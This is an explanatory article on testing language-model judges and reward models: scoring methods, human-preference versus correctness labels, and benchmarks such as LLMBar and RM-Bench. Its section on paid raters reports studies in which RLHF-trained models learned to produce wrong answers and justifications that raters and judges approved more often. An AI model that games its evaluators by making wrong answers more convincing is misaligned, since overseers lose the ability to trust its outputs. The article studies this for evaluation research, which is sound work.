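# Testing language model judges against verifiable correctness instead of human preference

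## How language model judges are tested and what counts as the right verdict

A language model judge is a language model that compares or scores the outputs of language models. A researcher gives it a user's question and one or more answers, usually with instructions on what to look for, and it returns a verdict, often with a written explanation called a rationale. This practice, known as "LLM-as-a-judge", spread because human evaluation is slow and expensive, and because many questions people ask chatbots have no single answer that a simple program could check against.

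*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described three forms of the task. In pairwise comparison, the judge is given a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer, for example from 1 to 10. In reference-guided grading, it is also given a reference solution. Pairwise comparison scales poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models compared. Single-answer grading requires fewer judgments, but it can miss small differences between answers, and its scores may shift when the judge model changes.

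Like a judge, a reward model evaluates answers. Developers train it, usually on records of which answers people preferred, to give each answer a single score. Researchers can test it in the same way as a judge by having it score two answers separately and counting the higher-scoring one as its verdict. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the two kinds of system are converging, because developers can also train models on a judge's verdicts.

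Some language model judges mark benchmark answers, and their marks determine which models lead the leaderboard. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, uses the open model Qwen3-32B this way. Other judges supply the reward in training. For mathematics and code, a program can often check an answer against a known solution, but for open-ended tasks developers now write a rubric, have a judge mark each criterion, and combine the marks into one number. This extends training to tasks without an answer key, but it also creates what *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) calls "a strong dependency on the quality of the verifier". Judges and reward models also choose among answers. In best-of-N selection, a system samples N answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest score.

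A judge's mistakes carry over into leaderboards and training. One that overrates long answers will push wordy models up the rankings and make models trained on its scores wordier. Zheng and colleagues tested 2023 models for this bias. They took 23 answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and pasted the reworded copy in front of the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. The same team found strong position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. When they swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 23.8%.

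### Scoring a judge

Researchers measure such faults with judge benchmarks, which are sets of answers with reference verdicts. Each item is usually a response pair, which is two answers to the same prompt, with one labelled as better. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the answer labelled as better.

Position bias can make a verdict misleading if the judge sees a pair only once, so Tan and colleagues use two-order scoring. The judge sees each pair in both orders and gets credit if it picks the better answer both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. Contradictory verdicts and double ties count as wrong. Suppose a judge faces five pairs, and in each pair answer X is better than answer Y.

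| Pair | Verdict with X first | Verdict with Y first | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X | 1 |
| 2 | X | tie | 1 |
| 3 | X | Y | 0 |
| 4 | Y | Y | 0 |
| 5 | X | Y | 0 |

A tester who always put X first would report four out of five, or 80%. Two-order scoring gives two out of five, or 40%, because on pairs 3 and 5 the judge chose whichever answer came first. Under two-order scoring, a judge that guesses at random each time gets 25%, and one that always picks the first answer gets zero. Either would score about 50% if each pair were shown only once, in random order, so percentages from benchmarks with different scoring rules are not directly comparable.

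When the reference verdicts are people's votes, researchers usually report agreement instead. Zheng and colleagues define agreement between two types of voter, such as people and model judges, as the probability that two randomly chosen voters, one of each type, cast the same vote on a randomly chosen question. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so agreement among the humans is 1/3. A judge that votes A matches two of the three people, so its agreement with humans is 2/3. A judge that always sides with the majority will therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other, even if it detects nothing they missed.

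Another weakness of raw agreement is that lopsided labels inflate it. If a person marks eight of ten answers correct and a lenient judge marks all ten correct, they agree 80% of the time. Scott's π, a statistic that corrects for chance, is (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement). Across both sets of marks, 18 of 20 are "correct", so the expected agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and π is (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about −0.11, which is slightly worse than chance.

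This happens with real judges too. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had thirteen models mark answers to 400 trivia questions, a task on which human markers agreed almost perfectly. Some judges that matched the humans on more than 90% of answers still gave a model an overall score more than 10 points away from the human one. Yet a crude program that only looked for the reference answer somewhere in the response ranked the nine tested models in nearly the same order as the humans did, with a rank correlation of 0.99. (Rank correlation measures how similarly two lists order the same items, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.) A test of a judge's single verdicts is therefore weak evidence of how well it ranks models, and a test of its rankings is weak evidence of how accurate its single verdicts are.

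### The original standard: agreement with human votes

In 2023, the obvious standard for testing a language model judge was human preference. Zheng and colleagues collected human votes in two ways. MT-Bench was a set of 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. Six models answered them, and 58 raters, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better. Chatbot Arena was a public website where anyone could put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply before learning which models they were. It received around 30,000 votes in its first month, and the team sampled 3,000 of them.

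The method gained credibility when GPT-4 agreed with the MT-Bench raters 85% of the time, compared with 81% agreement among the raters themselves. On the Arena sample, GPT-4 reached 87%. These figures exclude ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped, so the 85% covers only 859 of 1,343 comparisons. With those cases included, first-turn agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and humans and 63% among humans, compared with 33% for random voting.

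The comparison with humans also makes the judge look slightly better than it is, for the reason the three-voter example shows. Measured against the majority vote, GPT-4 scored 85% and an individual rater 90%, though each rater's own vote counted toward that majority. Many of the pairs were also easy to judge. The six models ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a base model with no training as an assistant, and agreement rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for badly mismatched ones. The finding still shows that in 2023 a strong model could stand in for a typical voter when the answers clearly differed in quality. It is much weaker evidence about whether a judge can tell two good answers apart, which is most of what judges have to do now.

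Human agreement is still commonly used. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) calls it a central requirement for reliable evaluation. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Chatbot Arena has become a company, Arena, whose leaderboard every major lab uses. The company now says it has moved on from human preference to measuring factuality and agents' abilities, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

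A judge's agreement with humans can mean that it matches their opinions of quality or their checks against a known answer, as two recent validations show. For *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people compared the quality of written arguments. Any two of them agreed only 56% of the time, and the judge matched the majority 72% of the time. A fairer test left out one person at a time and checked whether the judge or that person agreed more closely with the rest. The judge did at least as well in 84.1% of cases. That makes it a good proxy for this group, but the group was so divided that there was hardly a right verdict to find. In *AMA-Bench*, the judge matched 92.67% of 300 human labels, but those annotators used a reference answer to mark each response correct or incorrect, rather than saying which answer they liked.

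### One pair, two labels

The difference between the two standards matters most when they favor different answers. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which the question is how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. One answer is a single sentence that gives the correct total, 19. The other is a tidy derivation that splits the problem into two cases, solves each correctly, arrives at −15 < x < 5, and starts listing the integers from −14 to 4, but then miscounts them as 20. That range contains fourteen negative integers, zero, and four positive integers, which makes 19.

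A correctness label is a reference verdict fixed by an answer key, unit tests or some other check. In this example, an answer checker (the program or model that compares a response with the key) extracts the final answers, 19 and 20, and the short answer wins because 19 matches the key. A preference label records which answer a person, or a model standing in for one, preferred. A reader who likes to see the working and does not recount will vote for the long answer. GPT-4 also chose the long answer. Although it was instructed to solve the problem independently first, it repeated the long answer's working, including the miscount. When given only the question, it answered 19.

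If GPT-4's vote were used as the preference label, a new judge that picked the short answer would be right on one benchmark and wrong on the other. Zheng and colleagues presented the pair as an example of judge error and recorded no human vote on it, so how often people fall for such answers would have to be tested. They let their human raters see a reference solution for some mathematics and reasoning questions, which suggests that they did not fully trust unaided human preference on those questions either.

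*JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of subjectivity in judges, separates recorded human preferences from labels supplied by a benchmark. It puts the Arena votes in the first category and JudgeBench and several similar datasets in the second. The second category covers more than correctness, since it includes pairs that test whether an answer followed its instructions.

### Instruction following, then correctness, then style

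Tan and colleagues argue that a judge should apply three criteria in strict order, which gives a reason to prefer the right number over the better explanation in the integer pair. The judge should first check whether each answer follows the instructions, then whether it is factually and logically correct, and only then which style people would prefer. For example, if the question is "What is the capital of Spain?", the reply "1+1=2" is true but should lose to "Barcelona", which is false but at least attempts the question. "Madrid" should beat "Barcelona" because it is correct. Style can decide between two replies that both say Madrid.

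A pair of replies illustrates each level. For a request to put "A salesman is giving a presentation" into gender-neutral language, one reply changes only the word "salesman", while the other also turns the presentation into a slideshow, which nobody requested. For a question about the capacity of a noisy communication channel, one reply gives the correct 0.5 bits, while the other gives 0.79 because it uses the channel's total output power instead of the signal power alone. Both replies look competent, and a rater without the relevant training would struggle to choose. For a question about what a bomb is, one reply gives a sentence and the other a longer description, and the choice between them is only a matter of taste.

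Always ranking correctness above clarity is a normative choice. An answer key can establish that 19 is right, but no measurement can establish that correctness should outrank clarity, let alone that it always should. The standard prompt that Zheng and colleagues gave their judges lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and leaves the judge to weigh them. Under a rule like that, enough clarity can make up for a small error, which the strict ordering never allows. The strict ordering is plainly better for someone who will use the number in a further calculation, but a student who wants to learn the method might get more out of the flawed derivation. The ordering also gives little guidance where nobody can establish which answer is correct.

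Even if a reader accepts the ordering, the case for testing judges on checked answers depends on facts. If people seldom vote for wrong answers, preference labels will do, with no loss of accuracy. If they often do, researchers still have to show that the choice of label changes which judges rank highest, both on naturally occurring pairs and on adversarial pairs, where the builder has deliberately given the worse answer more surface appeal. The case also depends on which kind of score better predicts what happens when a judge trains a model or picks the best of N answers. Another factor is how many correctness labels are label errors, which name the wrong winner or name one when no winner can be defended. So is the number of "correct" responses that are flawed-reasoning passes, in which bad reasoning happens to end at the right answer. Even perfect labels are of little use once a benchmark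 is saturated, meaning that the best systems score too high for it to separate them. Checked answers also can't cover the many requests to language models that have no answer key.

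## When human raters prefer the wrong answer

How often people vote for wrong answers depends on who they are, how long they have and what the experimenter asks. Whether such a vote is an error depends on the rater's reason. A rater who prefers the miscounted derivation in the integer problem may lack the mathematics to catch the mistake, may be able to catch it but not take the time to recount, or may notice that 20 should be 19 and still want the answer that teaches the method. In the first two cases the preference label is an error, because the rater would change it once someone pointed out the miscount. In the third, the label accurately records a preference, and it is the wrong verdict only under a rule such as Tan and colleagues' strict ordering.

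A single vote doesn't show why a rater chose the wrong answer, but an experiment can narrow down the cause. Asking raters only whether an answer is correct, and paying them for being right, keeps their other priorities from affecting their judgment. Varying the time or effort a verdict takes shows how many mistakes come from haste, and mistakes that persist when raters have ample time suggest that they are unable to judge the answer. To find cases where raters knowingly vote for the less accurate answer, researchers can have the same person vote and also rate the accuracy of each answer. Most experiments use only one of these methods.

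### Planted errors and confident prose

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways. Some answers were correct, while others contained deliberate factual errors, spelling mistakes or bad grammar. Each kind came in versions of about 100 and about 50 words. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 377 American crowd workers compared the answers in pairs. Twenty "experts", who held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but had no special knowledge of the topics, judged a sample of 200 pairs. Wu and Aji converted the votes into Elo ratings.

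| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error, long | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several minor factual errors, long | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major factual errors, long | 1025 | 892 |
| No factual errors but bad grammar, long | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 |

If two answers' ratings differ by d points, the higher-rated one should win a share 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of comparisons, with a tie counting as half a win. The crowd workers' ratings therefore imply that a correct long answer beats one with several major errors only 59% of the time, compared with 83% for the experts' ratings. The major errors were obvious. One answer, for example, recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress. Even so, the crowd ratings imply that a long answer with several major errors beats a short correct one 58% of the time, compared with 31% for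 the expert ratings. When the long answer had just one minor error, both groups' ratings imply that it beats the short correct answer about 65% of the time.

Preferring a fuller answer despite a small slip can be reasonable, so these votes alone do not prove that the raters made mistakes. Wu and Aji also asked for separate ratings of accuracy, helpfulness and language. On accuracy alone, the crowd workers gave short correct answers 963 points and short answers with major errors 955. Neither length nor a preference for other qualities can explain that result, and raters did not need training to doubt the coffee advice. The most likely explanation is that many workers did not read closely. The site made them wait 20 seconds before submitting a verdict, which is less time than most people need to read two 100-word answers.

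In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied the tone of model answers, using hidden instructions to respond either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowd workers marked the errors they found, and the three researchers checked 300 examples of each error type themselves. The workers missed factual errors, especially in authoritative answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without special instructions, whereas the researchers found fewer.

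These were mistakes, since the workers were asked to find errors, not say what they liked. However, the experiment cannot show whether haste or lack of knowledge caused them, and the researchers' own marks are an imperfect standard because the researchers had a hypothesis to test. Hosking and colleagues also found that a bad overall impression can lower raters' judgments of accuracy. As an attention check, they sometimes showed workers an answer to a different question. Workers correctly rated it lower more than 97% of the time, but they also marked it as less factual, despite instructions to judge the facts regardless of the question.

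In another experiment by the same team, one group of workers marked errors in 900 outputs and another group gave each output an overall score. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The second group may have cared less about factual errors than about refusals, or they may have failed to notice the errors.

### Paying raters to find the right answer

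*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a language model's wrong answers more convincing. In RLHF, a model learns to produce answers that score highly with a reward model trained on human verdicts. The researchers paid raters more for correct verdicts, which removed the doubt about what raters valued.

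For one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a passage was right. They saw the passage, which was about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), and a model's argument for one of the answers. For the other task, ten computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. People working without a time limit had already established the right answers to the passage questions, and the programming problems came with an average of 34 unit tests each.

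| Task and reward used in training | Wrong outputs approved, before → after RLHF | All verdicts that were wrong, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model built for this task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Passages, reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

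The models' correctness barely changed after RLHF. On the passage questions, the raters' accuracy ended up at about chance or below. They were not trying less hard, since readers used their full three minutes both before and after, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs.

Lack of time must explain part of the failure to judge answers about the passages, since nobody can read 3,700 words carefully in three minutes, and readers with more time had been able to determine the correct answers. The errors in judging programs look more like a limit of skill. After RLHF, some wrong programs passed every test the students wrote, and the code was harder to follow. Wen and colleagues would have needed an untimed group judging the same outputs to measure the two causes separately.

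The claim that ordinary RLHF caused the change is weaker than it first appeared. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the code and found that the reward models for the passage task were never given the passages. The language model was given extracts so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from them. Training could therefore reward an argument for being plausible but not for being correct. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text and switched to a newer model with a longer context, training with the Chatbot Arena reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study or retrain on the programming task.

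Their criticism is about how the misleading answers were produced, and it doesn't undermine the raters' verdicts on those answers. Even before any RLHF, skilled raters with a financial incentive to be right approved 30% to 47% of wrong outputs. That finding is more important for anyone who wants to use human verdicts as labels.

Later work suggests that seeing a model's reasoning does little to help raters judge its answers. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had 19 undergraduates who had passed a test of mathematics and reading check answers to competition problems. Half the answers were wrong. The students gave the right verdict 83.6% of the time when they saw only the question and final answer, and 80.9% when they also saw the model's reasoning. With about 150 verdicts in each condition, that gap is too small to show that the reasoning misled them, but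 there is no sign that it helped.

Zhu and colleagues also followed an open model, Tulu 3.1-8B, through its training, this time with language models as the raters. They looked at wrong answers to grade-school problems that had fooled raters who saw only the final answer. When raters also saw the reasoning, they caught 71.7% of these before the model trained on preference pairs and 60.2% afterwards. This supports Wen and colleagues' hypothesis under a different training setup, though it doesn't show the effect in human raters. Across seven models, the more accurate ones tended to give justifications that made their errors harder to catch. If the same holds for people, human labels will get worse as models improve. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) had already reported a tension between how well a model performs on grade-school mathematics and how easily people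 can check its solutions.

People's seeming inability to find errors in reasoning depends partly on how the reasoning is laid out. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), readers found the exact step containing an error 66.1% of the time in ordinary step-by-step text, and 85.2% of the time when the reasoning was shown as an interactive graph.

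*Bias in the Loop* (2025) gives the clearest evidence on effort. Annotators checked an AI system's labels, and those who had to correct every label they marked as wrong corrected fewer labels and let more errors through. The extra work didn't make errors harder to see, so it must have discouraged annotators from looking carefully or reporting what they saw. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference, which suggests that Wen and colleagues' payments may not have fully prevented low effort.

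### Clinicians and researchers

Crowd workers are nearly indifferent to gross errors, but experts working in their own field are not. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, collected votes from more than 736 clinicians on answers by 13 models, including GPT-5, to medical questions. The clinicians also rated the answers from −2 to +2 on accuracy, harmlessness and other criteria. On questions about electrocardiograms, they gave 86.9% of answers failing marks for accuracy.

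In each comparison, the same clinician rated both answers and voted for one. Clinicians knowingly chose the answer they had rated as less accurate in 2.1% of about 5,200 comparisons, and the one they had rated as more harmful in 4.0%. In another 37%, they rated both answers as equally accurate, so something else must have decided the vote. Elhassan and colleagues add these ties to the 2.1%, report that 39% of votes carry no positive signal about accuracy, and call preference "a poor proxy" for safety.

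A contradiction puts the less accurate answer first when a response pair is labelled, but a vote for the clearer of two equally accurate answers does not. Taken at face value, the ratings suggest that clinicians rarely let other qualities outweigh a difference in accuracy that they notice. The 2.1% figure could be an underestimate for two reasons. Clinicians may rate an answer generously because they have already chosen it, much as Hosking and colleagues' workers let their overall impression affect their marks for factuality. The ratings are also the clinicians' own opinions, not checked against an answer key, so they don't count errors that a clinician missed.

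Expertise therefore helps most with errors that a knowledgeable person can spot at a glance. It helps much less when checking takes longer than the rater has, as it did for the readers and programmers in Wen and colleagues' study. Results from crowd workers probably overstate how often experts choose blatantly wrong answers, but they give reason to expect that experts will sometimes choose subtly wrong ones.

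Verifying a citation takes extra work, because a reader usually has to open the source. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed about 12,000 public votes on models that search the web. For a sample of about 800 conversations, they used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Answers with more supporting citations won more votes (regression coefficient 0.285), but so did answers with more irrelevant citations (0.273). These are correlations, and answers with more citations may have been better in other ways, but voters evidently did little to penalise citations that didn't support the text.

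Researchers seem somewhat more discriminating. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gathered more than 20,000 votes from researchers on long answers to scientific questions, with distracting formatting removed. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) analysed those votes along with a second dataset, ResearchQA. In both datasets, people preferred fewer but more diverse citations. In ResearchQA, they also penalised answers whose in-text citations did not match the reference list. But people can see that fault without opening a source, so this does not show that they checked whether the sources supported the claims. The preference for fewer citations did not hold on the scientific platform described in *OmniScientist* (2025), where answers with more citations consistently did better.

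Votes alone cannot establish whether style misleads people. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which analyses a French public arena, points out that stronger models may write better-structured answers because they are more capable, in which case correcting the ratings for style would remove real information about quality. A cleaner method is to change one feature of an answer and keep the rest the same. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a language model rewrote answers to exaggerate a single feature, such as jargon, while keeping the length about the same, and people compared the two versions. This design can show that jargon changes votes, but showing that it causes raters to choose wrong answers would also require pairs with a known right answer.

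### How stable preferences are

A label might also be unreliable because the rater had no firm preference to report. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu (2026) tested this with a method psychologists first used on photographs of faces. Fifty people recruited online each picked the better answer from 20 pairs of short chatbot answers. For half of their choices, a new page then showed the chosen answer and asked them to justify it. On four of the 20 trials, the page secretly showed the rejected answer, labelled as their choice.

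Participants objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. This failure to notice that one's choice has been swapped is called choice blindness. One participant had picked an answer linking the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The participant was then shown the other answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet, and praised its "specific and accurate information".

The experiment shows that people will often defend a choice they did not make, so a sensible written reason is weak evidence that a preference label is sound. It does not show that 91% of preferences are arbitrary, because participants did not see the original pair again and some may have noticed the swap but said nothing. 40% showed some sign of awareness, and some justifications drew on the answer the participant had originally chosen. The pairs had no answer key, so Wu could not measure how often the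 original choices were wrong.

Asking people the same question twice tests stability more directly. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their choices after three days, without seeing their earlier verdicts, and favoured the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. They were more consistent when they had first called one answer "much better" than when they had called it "slightly better". The comparisons concerned how a chatbot should use what it remembers about a user, which is largely a matter of taste, so consistency might be higher for questions with a clear right answer.

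Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters' inconsistency leaned in particular directions in two datasets, so collecting more votes would not average it out as it would random error. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. More votes also don't help if most raters trust a confident wrong answer, because a larger sample only makes the wrong label look more certain.

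Unreliable labels can also be hard to detect from a reward model's accuracy. Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's public preference data, where 13 of 100 randomly drawn labels were wrong according to *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025). Reversing another 10% of the training labels at random lowered accuracy on the unchanged test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. Which labels were wrong mattered much more. When Wu reversed the labels on the clearest 30% of pairs, the smaller of two reward models changed its preference on 23% of test pairs, compared with 40% when Wu reversed the labels on the closest 30%.

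## Test pairs in which the worse answer looks better

If raters tend to vote for long or confident answers, a judge can agree with them just by favouring length and confidence, so its agreement score does not show whether it checked the content. Adversarial pairs can show this because the wrong answer in each pair looks better than the correct one.

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, an early set of such pairs. In each of its 419 pairs, one answer follows the user's instruction and the other departs from it, so LLMBar tests instruction following, which Tan and colleagues later put ahead of correctness and style.

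### Building LLMBar

The 100 pairs in the Natural set come from older preference datasets but are much cleaner than the original data. The researchers read every pair and removed those where the label reflected only personal taste. In one dataset, for example, the task was to write a yes-or-no question, and "Did you have lunch today?" was labelled as better than "Did you attend the meeting?" They corrected other pairs by hand. A request to "invert" a sentence about snow-covered trees was ambiguous, so they reworded it to ask for a syntactic inversion and supplied a correct answer, "Covered with snow were the trees."

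The other 319 pairs form the Adversarial set, whose four subsets differ in where the worse answer comes from. Neighbor is the largest, with 134 pairs. To make one, the researchers took an instruction I from a public dataset D and searched the same dataset for a similar instruction I′:

I′ = arg max sim(I, I″), over all I″ in D with sim(I, I″) < ε

Here sim measures how close two instructions are in meaning, and the threshold ε excludes instructions so close that one answer would serve for both. A weak model, an early 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, then wrote the better answer by responding to I. For the worse answer, the researchers used the dataset's existing answer to I′, written by a stronger model or a person. It tends to read better, but it answers a different instruction.

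In one case, the instruction was to calculate the surface area of a cube with side 4, and the search returned a question about how to calculate a cube's surface area in general. The weak model answered the instruction with "144", which the researchers corrected to "96" (6 × 4²). The competing answer explains the method in full sentences and ends with the formula 6s². The judge should pick "96", because the competing answer never applies the formula to a side of 4 and its explanation includes multiplying a side by itself twice, which gives the volume.

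For the 92 pairs of GPTInst, GPT-4 wrote the similar instruction and ChatGPT answered it. In one pair, a user asks what "smaller fish to fry" means, and the worse answer explains "bigger fish to fry". For the 47 pairs of GPTOut, the researchers told GPT-4 to write an answer that looked right but did not help. Asked to make up a nickname, it offered "Nickname", while the better answer is a request for an interesting fact about the user to base one on. Most of GPT-4's attempts failed because they were either correct or obviously bad. The researchers wrote the 46 Manual pairs themselves. In one, the user asks what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017. The better answer is a single sentence about an independence referendum, and the worse one is a paragraph on Catalonia's location, culture and politics that never mentions the vote.

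To keep only difficult pairs, the researchers had four judges based on ChatGPT compare the answers in each candidate pair, in both orders, and dropped the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. They then read the remaining pairs and corrected or discarded faulty ones.

Two team members who had not curated the data judged a sample of 80 pairs by picking the answer that better followed the instruction. They agreed on 18 of 20 Natural pairs and 57 of 60 adversarial ones, or 94% overall. If their mistakes on the adversarial pairs were independent, each was right about 97% of the time. The 94% agreement is far above the 63% first-turn agreement among MT-Bench's raters, but the comparison somewhat overstates the quality of LLMBar's labels, because its annotators had one stated criterion to apply and the researchers had already removed pairs on which reasonable people would differ.

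### Judges that scored below chance

Zeng and colleagues tested models from 2023 with a plain prompt asking which answer was better. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, later tested four judges on the same pairs, each an open model fine-tuned on examples of verdicts. Scores are percentages, and guessing gets 50%.

| Judge | Natural | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual |
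|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.5 | 64.2 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 75.0 |
| PaLM 2 | 82.0 | 51.1 | 66.8 | 62.8 | 62.0 |
| ChatGPT | 79.0 | 17.9 | 29.3 | 43.6 | 37.0 |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 77.0 | 19.0 | 25.5 | 55.3 | 30.4 |
| AlpacaFarm reward model (human labels) | 70.0 | 38.1 | 30.4 | 51.1 | 32.6 |
| JudgeLM-7B (fine-tuned) | 62.0 | 23.1 | 26.1 | 46.8 | 28.3 |
| PandaLM-7B (fine-tuned) | 59.0 | 16.5 | 21.7 | 42.6 | 26.1 |
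| Auto-J-13B (fine-tuned) | 70.0 | 20.9 | 21.7 | 46.8 | 23.9 |
| Prometheus-7B (fine-tuned) | 53.0 | 22.4 | 17.4 | 27.7 | 32.6 |

These models are long out of date, but the pattern is still instructive. A judge can score as low as 18% only if it consistently chooses by some feature that is more common in the wrong answers.

ChatGPT scored low partly because the filter kept pairs that ChatGPT-based judges had failed on. That doesn't directly explain why LLaMA-2, which wasn't used in the filtering, did about as badly. But LLaMA-2 may have made the same mistakes as ChatGPT, in which case the filter also selected pairs that were unusually hard for it.

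The fine-tuned judges had looked much better on their developers' own tests. JudgeLM matched 82.4% of the labels on its test set, where GPT-4 matched 84.2%. On PandaLM's test set, PandaLM scored 69.0% and GPT-3.5 scored 64.4%. Scores from a larger version of Prometheus correlated with the reference scores on its test at 0.86, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4. Each test set resembled the data its judge had trained on, so a habit that raised scores in training, such as choosing the more fluent answer, would also have raised them in the test. Huang and colleagues suspect this happened. These judges were poor at judging instruction following even on the Natural pairs, but lack of skill alone would not bring a score below 50%.

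Huang and colleagues also suggest that the bias comes from training models to write fluent, wordy text. As evidence, they report that DeBERTa, which is designed to classify text, not write it, tied with JudgeLM on the Natural set and beat it on all four adversarial subsets. DeBERTa still scored below 50% on three of those subsets. A single comparison between models that differ in several ways is also weak evidence about the cause.

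The prompt also affects the judge's accuracy. Zeng and colleagues added rules telling the judge to prioritize how faithfully each answer followed the instruction and to mark down answers containing more or less than the user asked for. GPT-4's average accuracy over the four adversarial subsets rose from 73.1% to 80.8%, while ChatGPT's fell from 32.0% to 30.6%. GPT-4 reached 82.8% when it also wrote its own answer and a short list of criteria before judging. With the same rules, it scored only 76.6% when it explained its reasoning before giving a verdict, and the researchers noticed that its explanations were often biased further toward the polished answer.

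Even with the improved prompts, GPT-4 often chose the wrong answer in an additional set of pairs. Each instruction in this set required the answer to meet a constraint on wording, even at the expense of quality, and only the answer that looked worse met it. GPT-4 chose correctly in 46.6% of these pairs with the rules and 55.6% with the best prompt.

### RM-Bench's three styles

The two answers in an LLMBar pair usually differ in author, length, tone and content at once, so a wrong verdict doesn't reveal which difference caused it. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tried to vary style separately from correctness, using more than 1,300 prompts in chat, mathematics, code and safety.

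For chat, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, and the researchers then got it to insert a factual error by showing it 23 examples of the task. People checked that the original was right and the altered version wrong. For mathematics and code, GPT-4o answered each problem several times, and the researchers kept one answer that passed the answer key or unit tests and one that failed. For safety, they labelled responses using a rule about behaviour, under which the better response refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one that merely sounds alarming.

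GPT-4o's answers are detailed and formatted in Markdown, with headings, bold type and lists. The researchers had it remove the formatting to make a plain detailed version, then summarise that version to make a concise one. This gives three versions of the correct answer and three of the wrong one.

One prompt is about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box is both alive and dead until someone looks. One reward model gave 4.48 to a short answer that correctly says the experiment illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised the score to 4.66, so the model scored a longer wrong answer above a shorter correct one.

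To measure this systematically, Liu and colleagues compare each version of the correct answer with each version of the wrong one. Number the styles 1 (concise), 2 (detailed) and 3 (detailed with Markdown), and let A(i, j) be the share of prompts on which the reward model scores the correct answer in style i above the wrong answer in style j. The nine values form a grid, with three averages:

Easy = [A(2,1) + A(3,1) + A(3,2)] / 3

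Normal = [A(1,1) + A(2,2) + A(3,3)] / 3

Hard = [A(1,2) + A(1,3) + A(2,3)] / 3

The correct answer is the more elaborate one in easy pairs and the less elaborate one in hard pairs. In normal pairs, the styles match. Suppose a reward model has these invented accuracies, in per cent:

| Correct answer | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
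| Concise | 80 | 50 | 40 |
| Detailed | 92 | 82 | 60 |
| Detailed with Markdown | 97 | 90 | 84 |

The reward model's easy accuracy is (92 + 97 + 90) / 3 = 93%, its normal accuracy is (80 + 82 + 84) / 3 = 82%, and its hard accuracy is (50 + 40 + 60) / 3 = 50%. The overall average is 75%. Another reward model that scored 75% in every cell would have the same average, but style would not affect its accuracy.

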